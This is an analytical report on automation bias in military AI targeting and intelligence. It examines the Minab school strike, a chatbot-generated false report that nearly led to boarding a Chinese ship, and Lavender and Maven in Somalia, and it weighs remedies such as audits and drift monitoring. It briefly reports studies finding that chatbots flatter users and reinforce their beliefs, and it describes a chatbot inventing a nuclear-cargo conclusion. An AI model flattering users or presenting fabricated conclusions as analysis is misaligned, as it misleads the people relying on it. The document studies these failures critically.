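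## Are failures of AI targeting and intelligence systems harder to notice?

The West Point cadets could compare the AI's advice with a picture of the aircraft. An analyst who asks a chatbot to draw a conclusion from hundreds of intercepted messages has no such picture, and may have to repeat the whole analysis to check the answer properly. This is a good reason to expect some AI failures to stay hidden longer than Patriot's did. However, several features that people consider unique to AI also appear in the older accidents.

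### What machine learning changes

In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. Patriot's mislabelled tracks were also plausible and set off no alarm. But a language model can also give reasons for its wrong answer, so someone who checks the answer by reading it carefully may become more convinced that it is right.

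Defense One (2026) describes two relevant studies from early 2026. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gave users false confidence and reinforced their existing beliefs. An analyst who already suspects a ship of smuggling could therefore mistake a chatbot's agreement for a second opinion. Defense One presents both as findings about users in general, so they may apply less to analysts trained to weigh sources.

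Accuracy can also fall when conditions change, with nothing on the screen to show it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing that the US military's Maven programme correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven identified fewer than 30% correctly. An operator who relied on the overall figure in those conditions would expect about twice as many correct identifications as the system made.

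These data date from 2024 or earlier, so the current version may do much better. They are also a poor example of complacency, because people who use a system that is wrong four times in ten often see it fail. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 90% would be harder to notice, since nine answers in ten would still be right. Missed objects are harder to notice than mislabelled ones, because the operator has no label to question. A Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

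Engineers could read the older software, and auditors traced Patriot's failure at Dhahran to one rounded number. A machine-learning model contains a vast quantity of numbers that no engineer wrote, and people usually can't tell from them which images or questions will produce an error. Kahn and colleagues describe such systems as opaque and often a "black box".

The difference is smaller for operators, who don't read code in either case. They need something to compare the output with. Patriot crews, for instance, could call up a track's speed. An analyst given a conclusion drawn from many documents needs an equivalent, such as the supporting passages.

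Units that use the same model also share its faults. In a memo quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the Pentagon promises to put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million civilian and military personnel. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools, under different safety standards. But a former senior official quoted in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, two analysts using tools with different names could get the same wrong answer from the same underlying model and might then treat it as confirmed, as the two Patriot batteries did with their false missile in 2003.

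More people have a chance to catch a shared fault, and one correction can reach everyone. This works only if units pool the errors they find, which is difficult when each part of the government runs its own tools under its own rules.

The biggest change may be how much each person has to check. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 support staff instead of more than 2,000. If both cells handled the same number of targets, the staff time available for each target fell by a factor of about 100, for example from ten hours to six minutes. Much of the lost work was probably finding and copying data, so the time spent checking may not have fallen as much. But people who spend hours on a file sometimes come across facts that nobody asked them to look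 for.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The name Maven refers to both a Pentagon programme and a Palantir platform. The programme, Project Maven, trained computer-vision software to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and other images. Google left it in 2018 after protests and Palantir stepped in, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, combines data from drones, satellites, radar and text in one display.

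Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The program also takes in data from language models such as Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

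Maven is a decision-support system with several different parts. A wrong target could come from image recognition, from a language model's reading of a document, or from an old database entry that the software copied correctly. The 60% figure applies only to image recognition. When a strike goes wrong, saying that the AI did it or that a human approved it is too vague to identify the failure.

### The Minab school strike

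On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

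The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. A general from outside Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held on to it, according to members of Congress cited in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official told CNN the inquiry was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, KEYT relayed in July.

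Most of what is publicly known about the inquiry comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in the inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting in detail. That newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but the Russian newspaper Vedomosti lists the same causes in *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026): outdated intelligence, satellite images that were not updated in time and excessive trust in AI.

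The error in the data was much older than the war:

- By 2017: New walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the military compound it once belonged to. US databases continue to list the whole site as military.
- 2018: A satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
- 2019: An analyst spots the changes but records them in a system that has no connection to the main military intelligence database.
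- 28 February 2026: Missiles hit the school. Some Pentagon staff know within hours that the United States is responsible.

The wrong entry therefore survived for about nine years. One analyst had information that could have exposed the error, but it never reached the people responsible for the target list. The Decoder describes flaws in the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases and a delay in moving from one database to another. The New York Times adds that the site was thought to be an Iranian naval base, and Iran's navy had not been one of the agency's top priorities, so analysts had little reason to revisit the entry. None of these accounts suggests that AI created the entry.

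#### Did people rely on Maven to catch the error?

Bloomberg's sources said investigators nevertheless counted over-reliance on AI among the causes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

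If this is accurate, they made an omission error and, like the pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, misunderstood what their automation did. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

CNN's sources gave a very different account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three of them said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Someone who overrides a warning has put speed first, by their own choice or a superior's, rather than trusted the intelligence because the software raised no alert.

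Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if different people saw them. The public accounts don't give the number of targets that carried the same alert. If most of the entries for Iran were old, reminders to re-verify them would have been so common that they did little to single out the school.

Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. According to its report, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A human decision would still be compatible with automation bias. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven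 had recommended the site. If so, Maven did more than pass on a list, but its recommendation could still have followed correctly from a wrong entry.

#### Who had time to check?

Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

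Suppose it takes 30 minutes to compare a target with recent satellite images. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, which is more than 12 working weeks for one person or just over six working days for a team of ten. If one entry in 1,000 were as badly wrong as Minab's, the team would spend 500 hours to find it, which is very little compared with more than 150 deaths. Staff cuts also delay detection further, because with fewer checks, more errors pass before one is caught.

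Even the full team could not have checked every target on the first day, but it would not have needed to. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) describes preselected lists of verified targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, and cites a Washington Post report that they had added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was one of the new locations. If it was an old entry, the pace of the war is a weak excuse, because someone could have checked it in peacetime.

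Bad data is the best-supported cause of the Minab strike, since commercial satellite images confirm that the site had changed. There is also fairly strong evidence that commanders left too little time and too few people for checking, although it comes from anonymous descriptions of an unpublished inquiry. Automation bias is plausible but much less certain, because it depends on what staff expected Maven to do and which alerts they saw. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Palantir has since added functions that look for such data inconsistencies, and that Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes suggest that an automated check was feasible, but they do not prove that anyone was entitled to rely on one in February.

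### The false report about a Chinese ship

The false intelligence report of spring 2026 is a clearer case of AI producing the error itself. Israel National News gives CNN's account of the steps:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
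3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated through the military, which prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered both the error and the use of AI.

By then, according to two of CNN's sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. One source said the report "almost started a war". CNN gives no dates for the steps, so the length of the delay is unknown.

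The third step probably made the mistake harder to notice. A careful reader would have some doubt about a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but the same claim in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's description of the result as "a standard intelligence report". The officials who received it seem not to have known that AI was involved until they investigated. If so, they thought they were trusting a colleague, which is not over-reliance on automation in the usual sense.

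This kind of error can therefore spread to people who never use AI. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* likewise warns that AI in supporting systems, outside the formal chain of nuclear command, may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A rule that only humans may order an attack would not prevent this.

Automation bias is a likely explanation for the analyst's part. The analyst was working from intelligence about the manifest and could presumably have checked the chatbot's conclusion against it. But CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the manifest may have been misleading. The published accounts also do not show that the analyst was short of time. The military was at war and its leaders were urging staff to experiment with AI, which may have encouraged haste, but that is speculation.

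The case also partly supports human review, since officials stopped the operation. They seem to have looked closely because armed action was about to begin. A false report about something less dramatic might never get that scrutiny. One of CNN's sources said such errors had not been isolated incidents in the intelligence agencies since AI tools spread through the government, but gave no figures. Nobody outside the agencies can say how many false reports are still in their files.

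### Lavender and the speed of approval

The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected Hamas targets in Gaza, is partly about how long people spent reviewing its recommendations. Early reports claimed that soldiers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Together with the "rubber stamp" description mentioned earlier, this would suggest that orders left soldiers no time to check the recommendations, and perhaps that automation bias also played a role.

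In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues write that they think the claim about seconds was probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted, or Israel's rules of engagement. They leave the wider controversy aside.

Suppose commanders accept any recommendation that has at least a 90% chance of being right, and the software makes 1,000 recommendations that each have exactly a 90% chance. About 100 of the people identified would not be combatants, even if the software worked as expected and every soldier followed the rules. Those errors would result from the commanders' decision to accept that error rate and would not be evidence of bias among the soldiers.

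It would be automation bias if people kept treating the software as 90% accurate when it was right only 70% of the time, or if soldiers ignored evidence that a particular person was a civilian. To find out, someone would need to compare the software's recommendations with who the people actually were, which is very difficult after a strike.

The two accounts also overlap, since commanders can set a confidence level and soldiers can still approve whatever passes it without checking it. Kahn and colleagues argue that passive approval should be blamed on human error unless official procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without critical thought. For Lavender, the evidence they cite points towards command decisions but is too limited to rule out bias among the soldiers.

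### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Shabibi, drawing on a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, writes that Maven's software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, long before the Iran campaign. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and left a third without his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home.

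If the survivor is right, this was a fatal mistake, but the software may have made no error. It correctly detected a vehicle, and somebody then had to judge whether the people inside were a threat. The alert may have made them seem more suspicious, though nothing published shows what the commander saw or how much time he had. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, seven years later.

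For Somalia, Shabibi compares the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the Airwars figures behind the comparison, from the version of the analysis that The Intercept published. The deaths per strike follow from them:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
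| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

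Even the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is uncertain. The share rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If each strike is independent, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four, even if the underlying risk had not changed. The figures are therefore compatible with Maven making strikes more dangerous to civilians or having no effect.

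A change in the rules for strikes is also a strong rival explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). The effect is disputed. Informed Comment (2018) reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, told journalists in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard anyway.

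Whether or not the standard changed, the number of strikes rose before Maven arrived. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* cites Amnesty International's count of 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. The surge began in April 2017, so strikes averaged about 3.8 a month for the rest of that year and 3.9 a month in 2018. On these figures, the pace hardly changed when Maven arrived. Airwars' total for the two years after is higher, partly because it also covers 2019 and perhaps because the two groups count alleged strikes differently.

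This also weakens the comparison, because the "before" period mixes months under the old policy with months under the new one. Amnesty's 34 strikes would make up more than half of the 64 in that period. The casualty figures are also disputed. US Africa Command said al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, had an interest in making false claims about civilian deaths. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

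The Intercept's version of the analysis acknowledges that other factors contributed and that proving AI's role is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, is justified. The data cannot show that Maven increased harm, and they do not record what operators saw or checked, so they cannot distinguish automation bias from bad data or rushed orders. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules.

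## What shortens the delay, and what do military rules require?

On average, 1/(s × d) errors pass before staff catch one, where s is the share of cases they check and d is the share of errors in those cases that they notice. A unit can lower this number by getting operators to check more cases, helping them notice more errors when they check, or assigning some checks to someone outside the crew. Most experiments on these measures tested students or volunteers for a few hours, so they are better evidence of whether a measure works than of how long the benefit lasts.

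### Getting operators to check more

Trainees check an aid more carefully if they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 engineering students on the life-support simulation. They told half of them only that the aid could be wrong, and let the other half experience failures during training. The students who had experienced failures then opened significantly more of the readings needed to verify the aid's advice, though still not all of them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 5 of the 24 students accepted it, and these 5 tended to have checked little. Five errors are too few to show whether experiencing failures in training prevents such errors. The larger experiment with 88 students, described earlier, is better evidence that it can.

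Practice with one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed some faults or misdiagnosed some. A week later, all 45 encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust from training disappeared during the test. An air-defence crew that has practised only with missing tracks could be just as unprepared for a false track.

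This training takes simulator time and temporarily reduces the crew's trust in the system, which would matter if they faced a missile attack before their trust recovered.

Temporarily taking a task back from the machine also helps operators detect its failures. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people steer and manage fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges, over three half-hour sessions. For the first 40 minutes, everyone detected few of the automation's failures. Some participants then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. The benefit also appeared when the experimenters returned the task only to participants who had been monitoring badly, and this selective approach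 would save effort in a real unit.

It is unclear from this how often a crew on a long watch would need to take over. Crews also lose the machine's help during manual periods, so an air-defence unit would have to schedule these periods for quiet times or use a simulator. But operators would practise the manual skills that the students with the most automated aid lost.

Airports use another method, planting test cases among the real ones. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. This addresses a general tendency to miss rare targets in visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Two years later, Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of frequent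 targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again.

Planted cases also let a unit measure d, which it would otherwise have to guess. If analysts catch 24 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 75%. This estimate may be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Planting errors also helps reveal the system's real faults only indirectly, by keeping people alert to them.

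The main danger is that someone will act on a planted case or dismiss a real one as a test. That makes the method a poor fit for a live air-defence console, where a crew has perhaps a minute. It suits target lists and intelligence reports better, because a supervisor has time to remove the planted errors before anyone uses the list or report.

Accountability has had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots in the NASA experiment. If accountability works at all, its effect probably depends on what people are accountable for. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein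 said that militaries deploy AI targeting systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If commanders judge staff by the number of targets, staff have little reason to spend time questioning any one of them. Holding operators accountable for accuracy would also be unfair, and probably useless, if they had no means of finding the error.

### Making each check more revealing

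Extra checks achieve little if people see in the evidence what the machine has led them to expect. One remedy is to have them commit to a judgement before the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people a simulated AI's help in choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately. People still accepted some wrong advice, however, and they liked these designs less. The designs also mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking, which is a drawback in a measure meant for a whole force.

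Deciding first can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first seems to reduce automation bias partly by making people stick to their own answers, as most of the West Point cadets did. A targeting cell could require this step for a random sample of cases, but a Patriot crew facing a missile would not have time for it.

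A display of the machine's confidence is quicker to use. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes a simulator study of 30 instructor pilots using an aid that advised them how to handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so wrong advice could cause a stall. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Those who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls and more often reversed a response when appropriate.

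The pilots could benefit because the confidence figures were informative, but machine-learning systems may not provide such figures when conditions change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that a model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely as the data moved further from its training data. An operator could then see a wrong label with "97%" beside it, which is worse than a wrong label alone. Better-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but didn't make the final decisions more accurate, since people knew little that the model did not.

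Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations can still help if they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to vary how hard the task was and how much work the explanation saved, and found that overreliance fell when the explanation made an answer much easier to verify than to work out. Such an explanation lowers c, the effort of a check, in the earlier cost-benefit rule. For an analyst, a link to the exact intercept behind a claim is therefore likely to be more useful than a fluent paragraph of reasons.

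Adding a second crew member has mostly failed to help. Skitka's student pairs missed as many events as students working alone, and *Redundant Automation Monitoring: Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye* (Cymek, 2018) reports a similar result. People who shared the monitoring with a partner checked the automation less. A second person is more likely to help if they work from a different source and report before hearing the first person's view, though none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

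### How much of the job should the machine do?

Designers could avoid some of the problem by automating less. More automation helps with routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that this harm was most likely when a design moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In this respect, a system that sorts radar tracks and displays their speeds is safer than one that recommends which track to shoot at.

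The finding does not imply that less automation is always better. Let p be the chance that the machine fails in a given case, G the benefit of the extra automation when it works, and X the extra harm when it fails. More automation is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × G > p × X

If the machine fails once in 1,000 cases, X can be up to 999 times as large as G before the automation does more harm than good. Whether X exceeds that limit depends on the situation, because G varies far more than the machine does.

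Hawley's example of a saturation attack shows how large G can become. If 20 ballistic missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to authorise each engagement, the operator can authorise only six, and the other 14 arrive unopposed. When there are few aircraft in the sky and most are friendly, an operator has time to look at each one, so G is close to zero, but X is still the death of a friendly crew. A fixed level of automation will therefore be wrong some of the time.

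Air defence needs high automation for mass attacks, much lower automation otherwise, and a reliable way to switch between them. Switching can also cause errors. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director gave an order that was safe in one mode but fatal in the other. A display that showed the effect of the next command ("READY will fire") would address that mistake more directly than telling operators to be vigilant.

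### Monitoring that does not depend on the crew

Someone outside the crew can score the system's outputs against what later turns out to be true, without waiting for anyone to become suspicious. Suppose staff score 200 randomly chosen identifications from a system whose normal error rate is 1%, and investigate if they find six or more errors. The chance that they investigate is 1.6% if the error rate hasn't changed and about 94% if it has risen to 5%.

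It does depend on people finding the errors in the cases they score. If checks catch 80% of those errors, the chance of noticing falls to about 81%. A cell that receives 40 identifications a day would also need five days to score 200 cases if it scored every one, and 50 days if it scored one in ten. Missing or late ground truth lengthens the delay further.

A drift alarm can react sooner because it responds to changes in the data instead of errors. It might compare this week's images with those used to test the system, or warn that the share of radar tracks labelled as missiles has doubled since yesterday. Such a change may be innocent, or may mean that the enemy has started firing more missiles, so the alarm is only a reason to investigate. It would also miss a fault that has been there from the start. The database entry for the school at Minab had been wrong for years, so an alarm would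 have had no sudden change to detect. Finding that error required comparing the record with the site.

An automatic monitor needs evidence that won't fail along with the system it monitors. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had no such evidence. Similarly, an AI that checks another AI's report by rereading the same documents may repeat the other's mistake.

Random audits take little labor but protect few individual targets. American forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the one-month mark, according to O'Connor. At 30 minutes each, auditing one in ten would have taken 650 hours, or about four people working full time for the month. The audit would have given commanders a good estimate of the error rate and could have shown them that the process had gone wrong, but each wrong target would have had a 90% chance of not being checked. Protecting every site from errors already made would have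 required checking all 13,000 targets, which would have taken about 38 people.

### Reforms after the 2003 shootdowns and after Minab

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink the operator's role and the level of expertise the job required. The Army updated the software and later ruled out automatic engagement of aircraft, but not of ballistic missiles.

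That division fits the trade-off well because it keeps automation high where speed matters most and lower where friendly aircraft are at risk, provided that Patriot classifies them correctly. But there is little evidence that the reforms worked, since Hawley was still reporting similar errors in tests in 2017. The Army found it easier to change procedures than to keep people in the job long enough to become experts.

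Central Command's reforms after the Minab strike rely more heavily on technology. The Yeshiva World, summarising Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added open-source intelligence about civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an error it flags can remain in them and be encountered by later users.

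How independent the new check is depends on its sources. An AI that compares a target's record with new satellite images or public maps has a good chance of catching an error like the one at Minab, but one that compares several databases may have almost no chance if they all copied the same old entry. Using open-source intelligence makes the check partly independent, but the check still runs inside the platform that staff use to build the target list, and Palantir helped make the changes.

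Suppose 13 of 13,000 entries are as wrong as Minab's. A check that used fresh evidence and caught 80% of them would miss two or three, while a check that relied on the outdated record would miss all 13. If the better check also flagged 5% of the sound entries, staff would have to clear about 650 false flags to find ten real errors, or more than 60 for each one. Staff reportedly ignored such warnings before the Minab strike, so more warnings will help only if someone has the time and authority to hold up a target and check it.

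Staff may also treat an unflagged target as verified, which would recreate the omission error that Bloomberg's sources described. The Pentagon has published no figures on how many errors the new functions catch or miss. Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the United States also lacks a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. His essay is an opinion piece, but such an audit would provide the outside check that the reforms do not guarantee.

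### What US rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, or Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version dates from 25 January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require a second source of evidence, so a Patriot operator with one minute to decide and one symbol as evidence might meet the standard.

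Other parts of the directive are more specific. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators and commanders must be trained on the system's limitations in realistic conditions. Developers must test the hardware and software realistically, and test again after changes. These requirements address several causes of the older accidents, including confusion about modes and training that left out known faults. However, the directive does not require trainees to experience the system failing, the part of training with the best experimental support.

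Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Lawfare points out that the directive bans no type of system and only determines which need this extra scrutiny. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This rule could require a review of a change like Patriot's move from short stops in Europe to long deployments in the Gulf, if someone recognised the change as substantial. An unnoticed decline in reliability would not lead to a review.

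The directive exempts some supervised defences from senior review, including those that protect crewed bases and ships against sudden or saturation attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to qualify in at least some uses. The exemption makes sense given Hawley's point about mass attacks, but it removes senior review for the kind of system with the best-documented record of mistaken engagements. The general rules on design, testing and training still apply.

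It is unclear how much effect the review process has had. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, but does not make waivers harder to grant.

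The larger gap concerns software that recommends targets for people to approve. Maven is not itself a weapon, so the directive's requirements for weapon systems do not clearly apply to it. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this would be a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the software that fuses data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Either change would bring the rules closer to covering the 2026 cases, in which a person approved the software's output.

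The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill includes more of the measures that the evidence supports. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, allow them to intervene, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such a repository, the Navy could have connected the IFF faults that separate crews were treating as isolated problems. The published description includes no requirement for random audits, so the repository would still depend on people noticing and reporting problems. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill also does not specify what human judgement should involve.

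The Pentagon's operational test office would have to test the systems and show that they work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments", but the administration wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. If that happens, the office could run more of the "hollow" tests that congressional auditors warned about.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Annual reviews could help the policy keep up with the technology. However, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that an update that significantly reduced safeguards would risk friendly fire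 and civilian harm, and he asked how the new version would guard against those risks when forces use AI targeting recommendations.

### What international texts require

More than 50 states have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make sound judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. It also covers AI outside weapons, such as decision-support systems, which makes it broader than Directive 3000.09. But it is not legally binding, and it leaves each state to decide what training is sufficient.

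| Measure | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the system's limitations | Required | Recommended, partly to reduce automation bias |
| Practice with a system that fails | Not specified | Not specified |
| Information for checking the system | Understandable interface with status feedback | Methods and data that relevant staff can audit |
| Testing after deployment | Required after changes | Recommended throughout the system's life |
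| Random audits and scoring against ground truth | Not specified | Not specified |
| Minimum time or staff for checking | Not specified | Not specified |

The declaration comes closest to calling for continuous monitoring in its provision on AI that keeps learning or updating after deployment. Under that provision, states should make sure that such a system's critical safety features have not degraded, for example through monitoring. The same safeguard would be useful for systems that never update, because they can also become unreliable when the enemy changes its camouflage.

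Vagueness has some advantages, since requiring every operator to spend at least two minutes on each target would be sensible for a planned strike but disastrous in a missile attack. Rules could still set different minimums for different uses, or require each unit to measure how many planted errors its staff catch. Neither text does this, so a military can comply with both without knowing its detection delay.

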